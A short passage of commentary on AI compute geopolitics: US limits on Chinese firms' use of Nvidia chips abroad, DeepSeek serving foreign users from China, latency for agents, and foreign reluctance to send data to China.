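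The location of those chips matters more now that the US government restricts Chinese firms' use of Nvidia hardware abroad. Chinese firms can avoid that rule by serving foreign users from China, as DeepSeek already does for a large international user base. The distance adds a fraction of a second to each response, which matters little for an agent that works for several minutes. Foreign companies' reluctance to send data to China is probably a bigger obstacle, and more chips wouldn't remove it.
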